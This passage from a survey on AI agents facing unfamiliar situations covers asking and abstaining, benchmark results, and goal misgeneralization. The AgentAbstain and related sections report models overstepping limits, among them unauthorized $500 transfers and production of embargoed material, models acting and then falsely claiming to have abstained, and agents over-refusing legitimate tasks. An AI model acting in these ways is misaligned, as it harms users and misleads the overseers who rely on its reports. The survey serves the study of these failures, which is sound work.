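One theorem shows that if the inputs follow a distribution with such extreme outliers that their average distance is infinite, an agent that commits in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they try every action at the start. A second theorem shows that no algorithm can do well if every input is at distance T. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it loses about LT. The agent can't find out which world it is in without risking a loss that would ruin the whole run. This is "Heaven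 or Hell" again, with inaction as a third option that is safe but may give up a reward of 1 in every round.

The algorithm therefore needs some inputs that are only moderately unfamiliar. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes of side T^(−1/(n+2)) and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that this is harmful. It stops for good in a cube when

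average reward + margin for chance + L · √n · side < 0

The margin shrinks as the agent commits more often in that cube, and the last term accounts for differences between inputs in the same cube. If the average is −0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the last term is 0.01, the sum is −0.19 and the agent stops.

Inside the ball, the agent is not especially cautious and learns from its own mistakes. The ball only limits how bad they can be. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so a single mistake reduces the total reward by at most about 14. That is negligible over a million rounds in which each good decision can earn up to 1, but no number of good decisions makes up for a death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given T, since any loss becomes recoverable in a long enough run.

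The regret is at most of order

(L + noise variance) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(distance ≥ ln T)

The second term counts the rounds in which the agent abstains because the input is too far away. If the chance that an input is at least r away falls as 1/r², the agent would abstain for this reason in about 5,200 of a million rounds. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T.

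With one dimension, a million rounds and the constants set to 1, the logarithms multiply the first term by 191, from 10,000 to 1.9 million. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most one million, because it can miss out on at most 1 per round. The bound falls below that agent's maximum regret after about 24 million rounds with one dimension, and after about 10^390 rounds with ten. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

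The proofs also require that abstaining be available in every state, earn exactly 0 and leave the future unchanged. A fixed, known penalty for abstaining would matter little, since the designer could measure the reward for committing relative to it. But stopping in the middle of an operation is not neutral for a surgical robot, and the robotaxis that stopped during the San Francisco outage blocked intersections. If abstaining can be arbitrarily bad in an unfamiliar state, both actions are dangerous there and the agent again has to guess between Heaven and Hell.

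### Which assumptions a real system could meet

A small regret implies safety only if the mentor is extremely reliable. For a mentor to have a 99% chance of completing a million steps without a catastrophe, the risk per step must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. If the risk per step were 1 in 10,000, the mentor would almost certainly fail within a million steps, and an agent that failed equally often would have almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is nearly always safe.

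The mentor must also answer before the agent acts and always follow the same policy. Human supervisors are slower and less consistent than that. A robot that acts five times a second completes a million steps in about 56 hours, so even the 100,000 queries in the one-dimensional case would average one every two seconds over that time. People could answer that many only if the robot waited for them or if each answer covered a whole maneuver, such as a lane change. Each maneuver would then count as one step, and a million steps would take far longer.

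The proofs assume that the agent measures the distance to earlier states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states, which does not exist. If a detector misses 5% of unfamiliar states, nothing limits the harm from a mistake in those states, and a single mistake may be catastrophic. The agent must also observe the full state, so the guarantee fails if a camera lens is dirty, even if the distance calculation is exact.

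The mentor's policy has to come from a known class with a small dimension d, because the regret grows in proportion to d. Simple threshold rules have a small d, but a large neural network can fit so many arbitrary combinations of answers that its d would make the bound too large to be useful for any realistic number of steps. The smoothness condition is also a problem for machines whose actions lead almost exactly to one next state. The probability is then concentrated in a tiny region, so σ is close to zero and the 1/σ in the bound is very large.

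These conditions are easiest to meet in a small, well-instrumented system. One example is a chemical process with two sensor readings, where a slow but trusted planning program already picks the valve settings. A designer could train a fast policy to replace the planner most of the time, using the planner as the mentor. With only two dimensions, the number of queries stays manageable. The planner also follows one fixed policy, and 250,000 queries to a program cost far less than as many to a person. The designer would still have to check that similar readings call for similar settings, for instance near a temperature at which the reaction runs away.

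In larger systems, a designer can still use parts of the algorithms, though the guarantees would no longer hold. An agent could require a precedent for its proposed action as well as for the state, which takes little extra work if it already stores the supervisor's answers. It could also start with a record of the supervisor's past decisions. Plaut and colleagues expect that such data could significantly improve their bounds, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

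## Language-model agents that ask or abstain

A language-model agent works through a task by repeatedly writing a message or calling a tool, for example to edit a file or make a bank transfer, and reading the result. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, so the terms used for games and robots still apply. The state is the conversation and the tool results so far, and an action is the next message or tool call. The agent still needs a trigger for asking for help, and it still has to ask before an irreversible step. But it often doesn't know what the user meant, which the game and robot agents seldom had to guess.

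### Familiar requests with something missing

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old reports". The agent may have seen thousands of similar requests, so a novelty detector would not flag this one, yet it's unclear whether the user wants the reports deleted or archived. In a contextual MDP, the user's intention is a hidden context, which can differ between two users who type the same words. More training on such requests teaches the agent which meaning is most common, but not which one this user intends.

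Action probabilities are also harder to interpret, because a language model can word the same action in many ways. If it gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three phrasings of one message, the highest probability is only 0.3, although the message's total probability is 0.9. Some methods therefore measure uncertainty over meanings instead of exact words.

Because the agent can put its question in words, it also has to choose a question. Lin and colleagues describe a rule by Deng and others (2026) that picks the question q with the largest expected information gain:

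H(θ | h) − E[H(θ | h, q, a)]

Here θ is the user's intention, h is the history, a is the user's answer and H is entropy, measured in bits. The agent asks only if the best question gains enough information to justify interrupting the user. Suppose "clear out" could mean delete or archive, "old" could include last year's reports or only earlier ones, and all four combinations are equally likely. The entropy is then 2 bits, and a question about either point gains 1 bit. "Shall I go ahead?" gains nothing, because a user with any of the four intentions would say yes. Entropy doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be. Deleting reports that the user wanted archived is worse than choosing the wrong year, so the agent should ask about deletion first.

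Users can reliably say what they want, but they are less reliable about facts. An agent that doesn't know which database version a server runs should look it up, because asking would use up some of the user's patience and might not get the answer.

### Questions, permission, refusals and halts

Consider an agent whose user wants to move to a later flight with a window seat. It can hold back in four ways:

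- It can ask a clarifying question, such as whether an aisle seat would do, and carry on with the answer.
- It can request permission for an action it has already chosen, such as canceling the current ticket, which needs only a yes or no.
- It can refuse, which is an abstention before it has changed anything.
- It can halt partway through, which is an abstention after it has made some changes.

Stopping partway through a task can leave the user worse off than finishing it or never starting. If the agent cancels the ticket and then finds no window seat, stopping leaves the traveler without a flight. Asking permission to cancel would not necessarily prevent this, because the user may not know that the later flight is full either. The agent has to check for seats before it cancels the ticket.

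### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 language models recognize when not to act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and nothing conflicts, so it should act. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools, which gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. Software generated the environments and tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

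The reasons fall into eight scenarios. The agent can detect the first five from the instruction and the list of tools, and the last three only by using the tools. The last column gives the share of pairs in which a model handled both tasks correctly, averaged over the 17 models.

| Scenario | Why the agent should hold back | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The instruction leaves out a necessary detail | 51% |
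| Ambiguous action | The instruction fits more than one action | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The requirements contradict each other | 33% |
| High stakes | The action could do disproportionate harm | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The available tools can't do the job | 67% |
| Tool failure | A critical tool fails during the work | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Sources disagree, such as a file dated 2024 and a registry that lists 2025 | 28% |
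| Emergent risk | A serious risk comes to light during the work | 55% |

In about half of the pairs, the agent is asked to change something, such as by sending an email, and in the rest it is asked only for information. For tasks that involve a change, two checks must agree. A program searches the log for the critical action, and a language model (GPT-5.4, also one of the 17 tested) judges whether the final message refuses or asks for clarification. For informational tasks, only the final message is checked.

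Under joint scoring, an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both tasks right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Each model attempted each task once. The table shows paired accuracy (the share of pairs in which the model got both tasks right) and the abstention rate on pairs where the model had succeeded at the task it should do.

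| Model | Paired accuracy | Abstention rate when it could do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 59.2% |
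| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and held back on 59.1% of those they should not. They got both tasks in a pair right 45.7% of the time on average, close to the roughly 48% expected if the two abilities were independent. Success at one task therefore gives almost no indication that a model will hold back on the other task in the pair. Newer models may score higher, but better task performance alone is no reason to expect it.

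The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those that called for abstention, while Claude Opus 4.7 handled 76.5% and 79.0%. Half of the benchmark's tasks call for abstention, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If the real share were 5%, then in every 100 tasks Opus would fail about 13 more legitimate ones than Gemini and mishandle about 0.7 fewer of the others. Opus would be the better choice only if mishandling a task that calls for abstention were more than about 20 times as bad as failing a legitimate one.

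Models were hardly more careful when a task involved a change. They refused or asked in 63.0% of runs on those tasks and in 62.0% of runs on information-only tasks.

### Noticing too late, or noticing and going ahead

Models abstained properly in 59.9% of the runs in which they should have abstained. In 17.8%, they took no critical action but never told the user there was a problem. In 19.7%, they neither held back nor refused. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then claimed in their final message to have abstained.

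Liu and colleagues call this last group "post-hoc abstention". Of the 115 runs, 98 were on tasks that involved a change, which is about 4.4% of all the should-abstain runs on such tasks. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The 2.6% is not an exact count of late discoveries, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

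In 74% of the failures in the three scenarios where the problem appears during the work, the model went ahead after a tool result had revealed the problem. GPT-5.4, for instance, read out a label marking material as confidential and under embargo, and then produced the material. Better detection would not fix these failures unless something also made the agent stop. A designer could add a rule outside the model that blocks tools with lasting effects until a required check has succeeded. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

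### Whether stated confidence can serve as a trigger

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's confidence drops when a task goes wrong, even if the agent carries on. They used 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, had up to six steps to search and answer. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

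To evaluate the 954 stated probabilities, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. It sorts the probabilities into bins and compares each bin's average with how often those runs succeeded:

Σ_m (n_m / n) · |success rate in bin m − average stated probability in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of probabilities in bin m and n is the total. The agent's error was 0.125, and a standard correction fitted to the data reduced it to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect.

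This average concealed a large drift in the error: the stated probability was on average 0.166 too low at the first step and 0.320 too high at the sixth. Of all runs, 66% succeeded, but only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step did. These success rates and errors imply an average stated probability of about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, so a fixed threshold would treat the two situations almost alike. The correction used the same adjustment for all steps, so it reduced the early error but left the late one essentially unchanged.

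The stated probability also did little better than the step-number baseline. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.591, compared with 0.562 for the baseline, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose probabilities had a significantly larger squared error than the baseline's, although the baseline had an advantage because it was fitted to the data.

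These were short question-answering runs, so they don't show how confidence behaves over hours of work. They suggest setting the threshold separately for early and late steps. Chatrath and colleagues add a useful safeguard for reviews of finished work. They choose the review rule that uses the fewest resources while meeting a reliability target on one set of cases, then check, without changing the rule, whether it meets the target on new cases.

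### Coding agents that ask or assume

Coding tasks are convenient for studying when agents ask questions because tests can show whether an agent's guess was right. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes details from the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues. The agent can question a simulated user who has the full description.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) also uses an underspecified variant of this collection. Its main system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, divides the work between two agents. One reads the work history and looks for missing information, while the other explores and edits the code. This system solved 69.40% of the issues, while a single agent doing both jobs solved 61.20%. With complete descriptions, the figure was 70.80%, according to a comment posted with the paper.

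*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, gives further results. An agent that could not ask solved 54.80% of the issues. The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of issues, averaging 3.06 questions on each of those. Going by the article's figures, it solved about 66% of the issues it asked about, compared with about 44% for the agent that could not ask. On the issues where it did not ask, it solved 76.92%, compared with 77.56% for the agent that could not ask, a difference of one issue. In total it asked about 1,050 questions and solved 73 more issues, or one more for every 14 questions. Asking is worthwhile if an unsolved issue is a greater burden on the user than answering 14 questions.

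Using a separate detector also changed when the agents asked questions. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the work, after it had probably committed to an approach. The two-agent system asked 41.8% early and 43.4% in the middle. Asking more questions did not necessarily help. With Kimi K2.6 in place of Claude, the system asked at least three times as many questions but solved the same 69.40%.

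These results may be hard to repeat with busy users, who can misremember what they wanted or ignore a question. The issues are also public, so a model trained on the full versions might fill some gaps from memory.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on programming problems with missing goals, missing premises or ambiguous terms. When asked to "organize" a list, GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while the older CodeLlama-70B sorted it by ID in ascending order without asking. According to the same blog article, success fell from 89.02% with full instructions to 8.94% with ambiguous ones, but this drop mainly reflects how much information the researchers removed. Performance in a single exchange correlated only weakly (0.32) with performance over several, which is a more useful result for choosing an agent. According to the article, this suggests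 that coding and clarifying are different skills.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one in *Ask or Assume?*, often fail to ask necessary questions. Under the same limit of five questions, its own method better balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones for all four coding agents tested.

Guessing can do more damage when an agent manages live systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents received incomplete instructions for software operations and overstepped at least one limit on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that an action could affect a large part of the system.

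### Questions and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain credentials or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). When users interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions probably supplied information that the agent should have asked for.

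People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the work and intervene when necessary instead of approving every step. Alternatively, people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and some may have tired of the approval prompts.

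Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users approve carelessly, because most proposals may deserve approval. On his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) prefers an automated check called "auto mode" to constant prompts because of confirmation fatigue, but notes that the check would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

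A designer could have the agent ask only before actions it can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified both the calls and the reasons for stopping. The data cover one company's products up to early 2026, and they show how often the agent asked but not whether it asked at the right times.

### How training can discourage questions

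Suppose an agent attempts the same ambiguous task eight times in training and earns a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 otherwise. It guesses six times and succeeds four times. It asks a question the other two times, but nobody is there to answer, so it earns 0. The average reward is 0.67 for guessing and 0 for asking, so the agent learns to guess.

A simulated user who answers questions can change this. If an answer raises the chance of success to 0.9 and each question lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores 0.8 on average and is the better choice. However, a wrong guess still scores the same as an unfinished task. If wrong guesses carry a penalty of 5, guessing averages −1, and even asking a question that nobody answers is better.

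*EgoUseBench* (2026) shows how often a reward for outcomes could reinforce guesses. It tests agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view, and some requests could refer to more than one item. Four models reached the correct result in 78 of 112 runs on such tasks, and a reward based on the final result would have reinforced all 78. In 69 of those successes, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. It had received a clarifying answer in only three.

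### Training agents to ask or stop

One remedy is to reward agents for asking when information is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) creates suitable tasks by deleting details from complete instructions, such as "black" or "leather" from shopping requests and the object or its destination from household ones. Each task has a label for whether something is missing. The paper uses these labels for evaluation, but a developer could also use them in training to reward necessary questions and penalize unnecessary ones.

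Another remedy is to reward questions for what they achieve. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable. This should discourage questions that only sound helpful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to improve the questions agents ask about software tasks.

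Lin and colleagues also describe methods that teach abstention. R-tuning tests the model on questions with known answers, then trains it to add an expression of certainty when it answers the ones it got right and of uncertainty when it answers the rest. A method by Pan and others (2026) applies to whole tasks. It rewards abstaining when the attempt would have failed and penalizes it when the attempt would have succeeded. If the reward and penalty are equal, abstaining brings a net reward on average only when the chance of success is below 50%. If the reward is five times the penalty, that threshold rises to 83%.

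Such rewards can also teach an agent to manipulate its uncertainty signal without making fewer errors. A smaller model trained to imitate the agent may copy its confidence without gaining its skill.

Lin and colleagues' review gives no figures for how much this training reduces the number of completed tasks. The nearest comparison in AgentAbstain is between Gemini 3 Flash and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy on tasks that the agent should not do rose from 43.6% to 65.4%, while accuracy on legitimate tasks fell only from 91.7% to 90.5%. This shows that one model can be much better at abstaining than another and still complete almost as many legitimate tasks. But the two models differ in more than their training to abstain, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a particular training method. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with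 the reward for asking or abstaining and one without it, and compare them on both complete and defective instructions.

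## Training for the shift instead of asking

An agent that asks for help must recognize in time that it needs help, and its supervisor must be able to answer. If designers can create the unfamiliar situation before deployment, the agent can practice in it and may not need to ask.

### Domain randomization

The usual way to widen training is domain randomization, in which each episode takes place in a slightly different version of a simulator. The designer chooses a range for each setting, and the simulator draws new values from it for each episode. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot this way, varying ground friction from 0.05 to 2.0, motor strength from 50% to 150% of normal, and trunk mass from 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above. They also restricted how far the joints could move, and gradually widened all the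 randomization ranges as the robot improved.

Training then maximizes the average return over all these versions. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually first build a simulator and calibrate it to be close to the real system, so that the random versions cover how reality may differ from it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory can cope with more variation than those that react only to the current observation.

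A narrow range of training conditions leaves the agent unprepared, but a wide one can make it too cautious. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained a simulated two-legged robot of about 19 kg with payloads of up to 20 kg and very slippery floors. The robot learned to crouch so low that it walked on its knees, which is stable under most conditions but was not the intended gait. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, attribute poor results of randomization to drawing every setting with equal probability. Their algorithm trains the robot more often in the settings where its behavior differs most from its behavior in a reference simulator.

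An average also gives little weight to rare situations. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a situation makes up 0.1% of training, the worst behavior in it lowers the average by at most 0.001. Randomization may vary the wrong things. In CoinRun, almost everything differed between training levels except the coin's position.

### How a wrong goal survives training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze this problem mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their main example is a mouse in a maze that earns a reward for reaching the cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

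They measure a policy's failure in a level θ by its regret. Here the comparison is with the best possible policy for that level, not with a mentor:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return under the true goal. For a distribution of levels, G is the average over them.

A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible. For example, when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can run to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese.

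Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Suppose training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, one of the policies training could find is optimal for the proxy in deployment but loses more than βC of the true return there.

For example, if α is 0.001, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, a proxy-seeking policy loses nothing in 99.9% of training levels, so it loses at most 0.001 on average. In deployment, it can lose more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Testing it on more training levels would hardly help. If the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 90,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.001.

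The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy, not that it will.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

The alternative is to judge a policy by the distribution of levels Λ on which it does worst. This objective is minimax expected regret:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

In practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels become common in training. Dennis and others introduced this approach in 2020 and called it unsupervised environment design.

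Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best by this measure loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in all of them, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the proxy-seeking policy has a regret of more than 0.8 on some levels, so a method that gets within 0.001 of the optimum can't produce it.

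The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect. If it only finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the agent can lose up to ε + η. With η = 0.3, the limit in the example would rise from 0.001 to 0.301.

The theorem's guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. No policy can guarantee a regret below 0.5 over both versions of this level. The theorem then allows the agent to lose up to 0.5 in other levels as well, even where it could have avoided any loss. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary may keep choosing levels like the one with the doors, where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar refinement, which would continue to reduce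 regret in the remaining levels.

The adversary has to maximize regret. It can't just look for levels with a low return, as methods for robust decision processes do. A level in which walls surround the cheese has the lowest possible return but no regret, because no policy can do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimize return, for most training mixtures about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way performed badly even in ordinary levels.

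### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. The first was the maze with the cheese in the corner. In the second, "cheese on a dish", the cheese normally sits on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third, "keys and chests", adapts Langosco and colleagues' game, and the proxy is to collect keys. Training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests.

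They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random level generator from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. All agents learned with PPO, and the methods differed in how they chose training levels:

- Domain randomization took new levels straight from the generator.
- Prioritized level replay (PLR) estimated the regret of random levels, stored up to 4,096 with the highest regret, and trained the agent only on stored levels.
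- ACCEL did the same but also made small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and kept the new versions if their regret was high.

PLR and ACCEL were each run with two estimates of regret. The sampled estimate uses the highest return the agent has earned on a level in place of the best possible return. The exact estimate uses a path-finding algorithm to compute the best possible return, which is feasible in small mazes but rarely in realistic tasks.

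| Method | Regret estimate | Cheese in the corner, 1% distinguishing levels | Keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | none | pursued the proxy | pursued the proxy below about 10% |
| PLR | sampled | generalized correctly | adversary did not favor distinguishing levels |
| PLR | exact | generalized correctly | adversary favored distinguishing levels |
| ACCEL | sampled | generalized correctly | did worse than randomization |
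| ACCEL | exact | generalized correctly | generalized correctly at every nonzero share |

Domain randomization needed only about 1% distinguishing levels in the cheese on a dish environment. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so there is no single safe percentage.

ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. According to the reported settings, each run in the two simpler mazes drew about 1.6 million random levels. At the lowest share, only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing, but ACCEL could multiply these by making altered copies. The other regret-based methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. PLR was at a disadvantage because it could only replay levels the generator had already produced.

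ACCEL's failure with sampled regret in keys and chests matters more for practice, because designers will usually have to estimate regret from samples. When there were only three chests, the agent rarely earned a high return by luck, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low. As a result, the adversary did not select the levels that would have corrected the agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one fixed maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Even with the better methods, some agents that had generally learned the right goal still did badly at a few positions.

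Longer training only partly made up for the lack of an adversary. In the cheese-on-a-dish environment, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The researchers had also made the proxy in this maze easy to learn by showing the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When each appeared once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. We can therefore infer little about other tasks from the exact thresholds, but searching for high-regret levels has a clear advantage.

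### What the designer has to supply

Some part of the training system must be able to produce distinguishing levels, though the designer doesn't need to know which levels those are or what the proxy is. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so no method could succeed when the generator produced none. When the researchers let ACCEL also move the cheese at random, it generalized correctly even then. Someone therefore has to include the cheese's position among the things that can vary. For a real robot, this means anticipating what may change, but not how the agent will misbehave when it does.

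The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels. If it mistakenly favored the corner, the adversary would measure regret against the wrong goal and train the agent to pursue that goal. Designers are most likely to make such mistakes in unusual situations they have not thought about. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent that learns from an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training.

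Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches for cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and they cite Trinh and colleagues' work on asking an expert.

Training must also come close to the minimax solution. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), an agent can solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions. Earlier methods did not guarantee that they would reach this equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that provably converges and that outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

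### Adapting after the shift

Some changes happen only after deployment. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists friction, motor heating, payload and wear among the conditions that drift. An agent can adapt by estimating the new conditions from recent experience or by training further.

Li and colleagues' robot does the former. A separate network estimates the trunk mass and joint limits from the last 0.4 seconds of movement and gives them to the policy, which doesn't change. The real robot kept walking with one leg fully locked or with a 5 kg payload, while policies without this estimate failed. However, the simulator had already included payloads of up to 7 kg. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) argues that such methods only select the best match among the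 dynamics in the training distribution. They can reduce the excessive caution caused by wide randomization, but they give no assurance for changes that the designer left out.

Dai and colleagues changed the policy itself, in three steps:

1. They ran 20 versions of the policy on the real robot under the new conditions and recorded about 30 minutes of movement.
2. They used the recordings to adjust a neural network that predicts how the robot moves.
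3. They trained the policy inside this learned model, with no further use of the robot.

The original policy had trained with at most 3 kg of extra mass. It failed all five trials with a 15 kg payload and all five on an oiled surface. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and in all five on the oil. The simulated comparison is more informative because these tests had only five trials per condition. It measures how many ten-second stretches the robot completed without failure, with a friction of 0.25 on the slippery floor.

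| Method | 15 kg payload | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization, conditions inferred from recent experience | 70% | 95% |
| Retraining with estimated mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The zeros for wide randomization come from the crouching gait, which the researchers counted as a failure. Retraining with estimated mass and friction failed on the slippery floor because the friction estimate was 0.89.

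A learned model can be wrong where it has little data, and the policy may exploit its errors. One model trained on a single policy's movements predicted stable walking for a policy that fell immediately in the full simulator. Dai and colleagues therefore penalized the policy for entering states where an ensemble's predictions disagreed. In another simulated test, on a slippery floor, the success rate was 93.6% with the penalty, 77.6% without it, and 60.4% with a penalty ten times as large.

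Other methods learn directly on the robot. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), researchers attached weights to two legs of a four-legged robot, and it improved its walking in four minutes without receiving any rewards. The critic, a network from the original training that predicts future reward, guided the changes. This suits altered physics, but it probably wouldn't correct a wrong goal. A CoinRun critic that had learned to predict reward at the far wall would reinforce running past the coin.

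Further training with a correct reward may still leave the old goal partly in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach an object of one shape and color, then trained most of them to reach a different one. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, features of the first goal still attracted the agents, even when the new goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the color red, the agents learned much less about what was new in the second. These were toy mazes, but the result is a reason to retest an agent in situations where the old and new goals conflict.

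### Mistakes made while learning

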